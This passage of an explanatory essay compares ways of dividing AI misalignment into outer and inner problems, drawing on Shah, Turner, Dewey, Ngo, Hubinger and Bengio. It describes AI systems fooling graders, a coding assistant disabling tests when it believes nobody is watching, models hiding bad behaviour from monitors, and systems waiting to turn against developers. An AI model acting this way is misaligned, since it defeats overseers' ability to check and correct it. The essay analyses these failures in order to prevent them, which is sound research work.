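The DeepMind paper (Shah et al.) puts much of this into practice. It uses the two categories to explain where misalignment comes from, but organises its research around other ideas. *Amplified oversight* means using AI to help people judge AI, for example by having two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers. The aim is feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all the system's reasons and had unlimited time to reflect. *Robust training* widens the range of situations in which the system receives that feedback, focusing on those that cause failures. In case both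 fall short, a second line of defence is to monitor the system and limit what it can access.

One commenter on Shah's proposal thought the original terms became popular because they seemed to divide the work neatly. One research group could solve outer alignment, another could solve inner alignment, and someone could combine the results. Shah's steps are less independent, because the people searching for bad behaviour need to know what the others have decided counts as bad. Byrnes also warns against expecting two unrelated solutions. Tools for inspecting a network's internals, for instance, could both improve the rewards and reveal what the system has learned from them.

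### Does the division make alignment harder?

Alex Turner, who worked on the perfect-labels experiment, objects to the two-step plan itself. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he imagines developers who want an AI system to make diamonds. Following the plan, they write a grader that scores every course of action by how many diamonds it seems likely to produce. They then train the system to care only about getting a high score.

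Turner points out that this system is not optimizing for diamonds, so it will choose a plan that produces none if the plan fools the grader. A very capable system will search hard for such plans, so the developers need a grader that no plan can fool. Turner is 95% confident that graders for real-world tasks will always have weaknesses, because there are so many possible plans for a system to try. He notes that nobody knows how to write a safe objective even for copying one strawberry and then doing nothing else.

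Turner thinks developers have created this difficulty for themselves by assuming that a reward must express the goal they want the system to have. He compares a reward to a chisel, which shapes a statue but doesn't have to look like it. He thinks developers should use rewards to build a system that cares about diamonds, without requiring it to care about anyone's evaluation of its plans. His main evidence that this is possible is that people didn't get their values by adopting the brain's reward signal as their goal.

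Byrnes defends the idea of outer misalignment for rewards that depend only on outward behaviour. Suppose a reward function already gives points exactly when a system does what its designers want. Replacing it with one that sometimes rewards unwanted behaviour, or fails to reward wanted behaviour, seems likely only to make things worse. A name for that kind of mistake is useful. But Byrnes thinks training on outward behaviour alone is a terrible plan, so his defence of the terms applies to a method he wouldn't use.

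His argument also has exceptions. A dog rewarded only for a complete trick may never earn a treat, so trainers begin by rewarding half-finished attempts. Those treats don't match the behaviour the trainer ultimately wants, but they help the dog learn it. The perfect-labels experiment is the opposite kind of exception, because training only on honest solutions made a model cheat more. Both cases support Turner's claim that a reward can teach something different from what it seems to express.

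Other evidence is less favourable to Turner, who expected that systems probably wouldn't make reward their main aim. The o3 checkpoints sided with the grader more often as reinforcement learning continued, although nobody had set out to train this behaviour. If a system seeks the grader's approval anyway, the grader's weaknesses matter whether or not the developers' plan relied on it. Developers who got a system to care about diamonds would also still have to find out how its concept of a diamond applied in a very unfamiliar environment.

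Turner says his criticism doesn't apply to everything people have called outer and inner alignment. It has little force against Shah's steps, which require good feedback and good behaviour in new situations but not that the system value the feedback.

### Evaluation breakdown and high-level distribution shift

Daniel Dewey proposed different terms in *My understanding of the alignment problem*, partly to avoid arguments about what counts as inner or outer. One is *evaluation breakdown*, which happens when a system's behaviour becomes too sophisticated for its evaluators to understand, so the system can earn good evaluations by hiding bad results. Dewey compares this to a company that uses its money and expertise to keep regulators uninformed.

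In a *high-level distribution shift*, the broader situation changes but the basic workings of the system's surroundings stay the same, so the system remains competent while its behaviour becomes harmful. For example, a system running a company might keep maximising profit during a national emergency, or start committing fraud once it could get away with it.

Dewey says that evaluation breakdown and high-level distribution shift correspond roughly to outer and inner alignment. In the pull-request case, the programmers judged every training request correctly, so their evaluation hadn't broken down. The human farms therefore result from high-level distribution shift, and we can conclude this without deciding how to score a coerced merge.

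Ngo objected that the term "distribution shift" misses the real danger. A system could stay in the same environment and become more intelligent until it realised that it could turn against its developers. Similarly, people were still in their ancestral environment when they developed the skills and goals that made them dangerous to other species. They then used those skills and goals to change that environment.

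Dewey replied that both examples fit his categories, because a system that misbehaves in use has usually either behaved that way in training without anyone noticing or met a situation unlike those in training. Ngo answered that this would make any catastrophe a distribution shift by definition, since the system caused no catastrophes in training. He compared it, admitting the comparison was unfair, to explaining the harm people do by saying that some of them now live in different places from their ancestors.

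Ngo's answer goes slightly too far. If a system conceals small losses from its evaluators throughout training, then bankrupts a company by concealing larger ones in the same way, the failure is mainly evaluation breakdown. But his objection is convincing for a system that is waiting for an opportunity to cause harm. The situation in which it acts will always differ in some way from those in training, so developers learn little from being told that there was a difference.

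### What should developers do differently?

Ngo recommends switching between definitions according to purpose. He thinks asking how the original reward would score a failure is the best way to connect with mainstream machine learning, but draws too much attention to the failures of existing systems. For future systems that pursue goals, he mainly uses his definition based on what a policy is trying to achieve. For systems that keep learning after deployment, he usually asks how hard their goals are to change. He finds a definition based on the stakes of each decision more useful when evaluators also have to decide whether to shut a system down.

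A commenter asked whether Ngo's definitions always give the same answers, and they don't. The human farms example has no definite label when researchers try to apply the original reward, but it counts as inner misalignment when researchers ask which changes to the rewards would have helped. Researchers who switch definitions therefore need to say which one they are using.

For someone repairing a system, the details of a failure matter more than whether it is labeled outer or inner misalignment. This would be true, for example, if a company discovered that its coding assistant sometimes disables tests instead of fixing the code.

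| What the developers find | What to try first |
|---|---|
| An automatic checker gave full marks for disabled tests during training | Correct the checker and retrain |
| The checker was right, but no training task allowed the assistant to disable tests | Add tasks that do |
| The assistant disables tests only when it believes that nobody is watching | Inspect its internal activity and restrict its access |

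The developers can investigate whether the checker was faulty, tasks were missing from training, or the assistant was concealing its cheating, all without deciding how the original reward extends to new situations. By Shah's feedback test, a faulty checker is outer misalignment, while missing tasks and concealed cheating are both inner misalignment if the feedback was good. These two inner problems may need different remedies, because adding the missing tasks would help an assistant that had never seen them but might only teach a deceptive one to hide its cheating better, so the developers can't choose a remedy from the label "inner" alone.

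Hubinger divides inner alignment further for this reason. In early 2024 he gave a 5–10% chance of catastrophe from misaligned goals that arise in pre-training alone, 10–15% from reinforcement learning that brings out a malicious character, and 20–25% from training on long-term tasks that reward gaining resources and power. By late 2025 he had lowered the figure for pre-training to 1–5%, because larger models had not become misaligned that way. He wants researchers to study the danger from long-term tasks by deliberately building small models with the problem. Because they would know what was wrong with these models, they could check whether a fix had worked.

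He also argues that inspecting a model's internal activity may remain useful when behavioural tests fail. A more capable model can get better at acting aligned during a test without necessarily getting better at keeping the pretence out of its thoughts. The DeepMind paper warns that if developers use a monitor's verdicts as training rewards, the system may learn to hide bad behaviour from the monitor.

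Another option is to block dangerous actions whatever caused them. Bengio and colleagues propose a separate AI system that makes predictions but has no goals of its own. It would block an action that was too likely to violate even one plausible interpretation of the safety rules. If forcing people to merge code was acceptable under one interpretation but almost certainly forbidden under another, the system would block the farms without anyone having to choose between the interpretations. But it would also block more harmless actions as the number of plausible interpretations grew.

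The division between outer and inner misalignment is most useful for checking whether an argument for safety has a gap. Before releasing a system, developers may write a safety case, a structured argument that it won't cause serious harm. The DeepMind paper describes one kind based on incentives, in which developers argue that the system should be pursuing the intended goal because training rewarded the intended behaviour. Even if every reward was correct, the system could have learned a different goal, and it is unclear how developers could show that training covered enough situations to rule this out. They would need other evidence, such as proof that the system is incapable of serious harm or that overseers would catch a harmful action in time to stop it.
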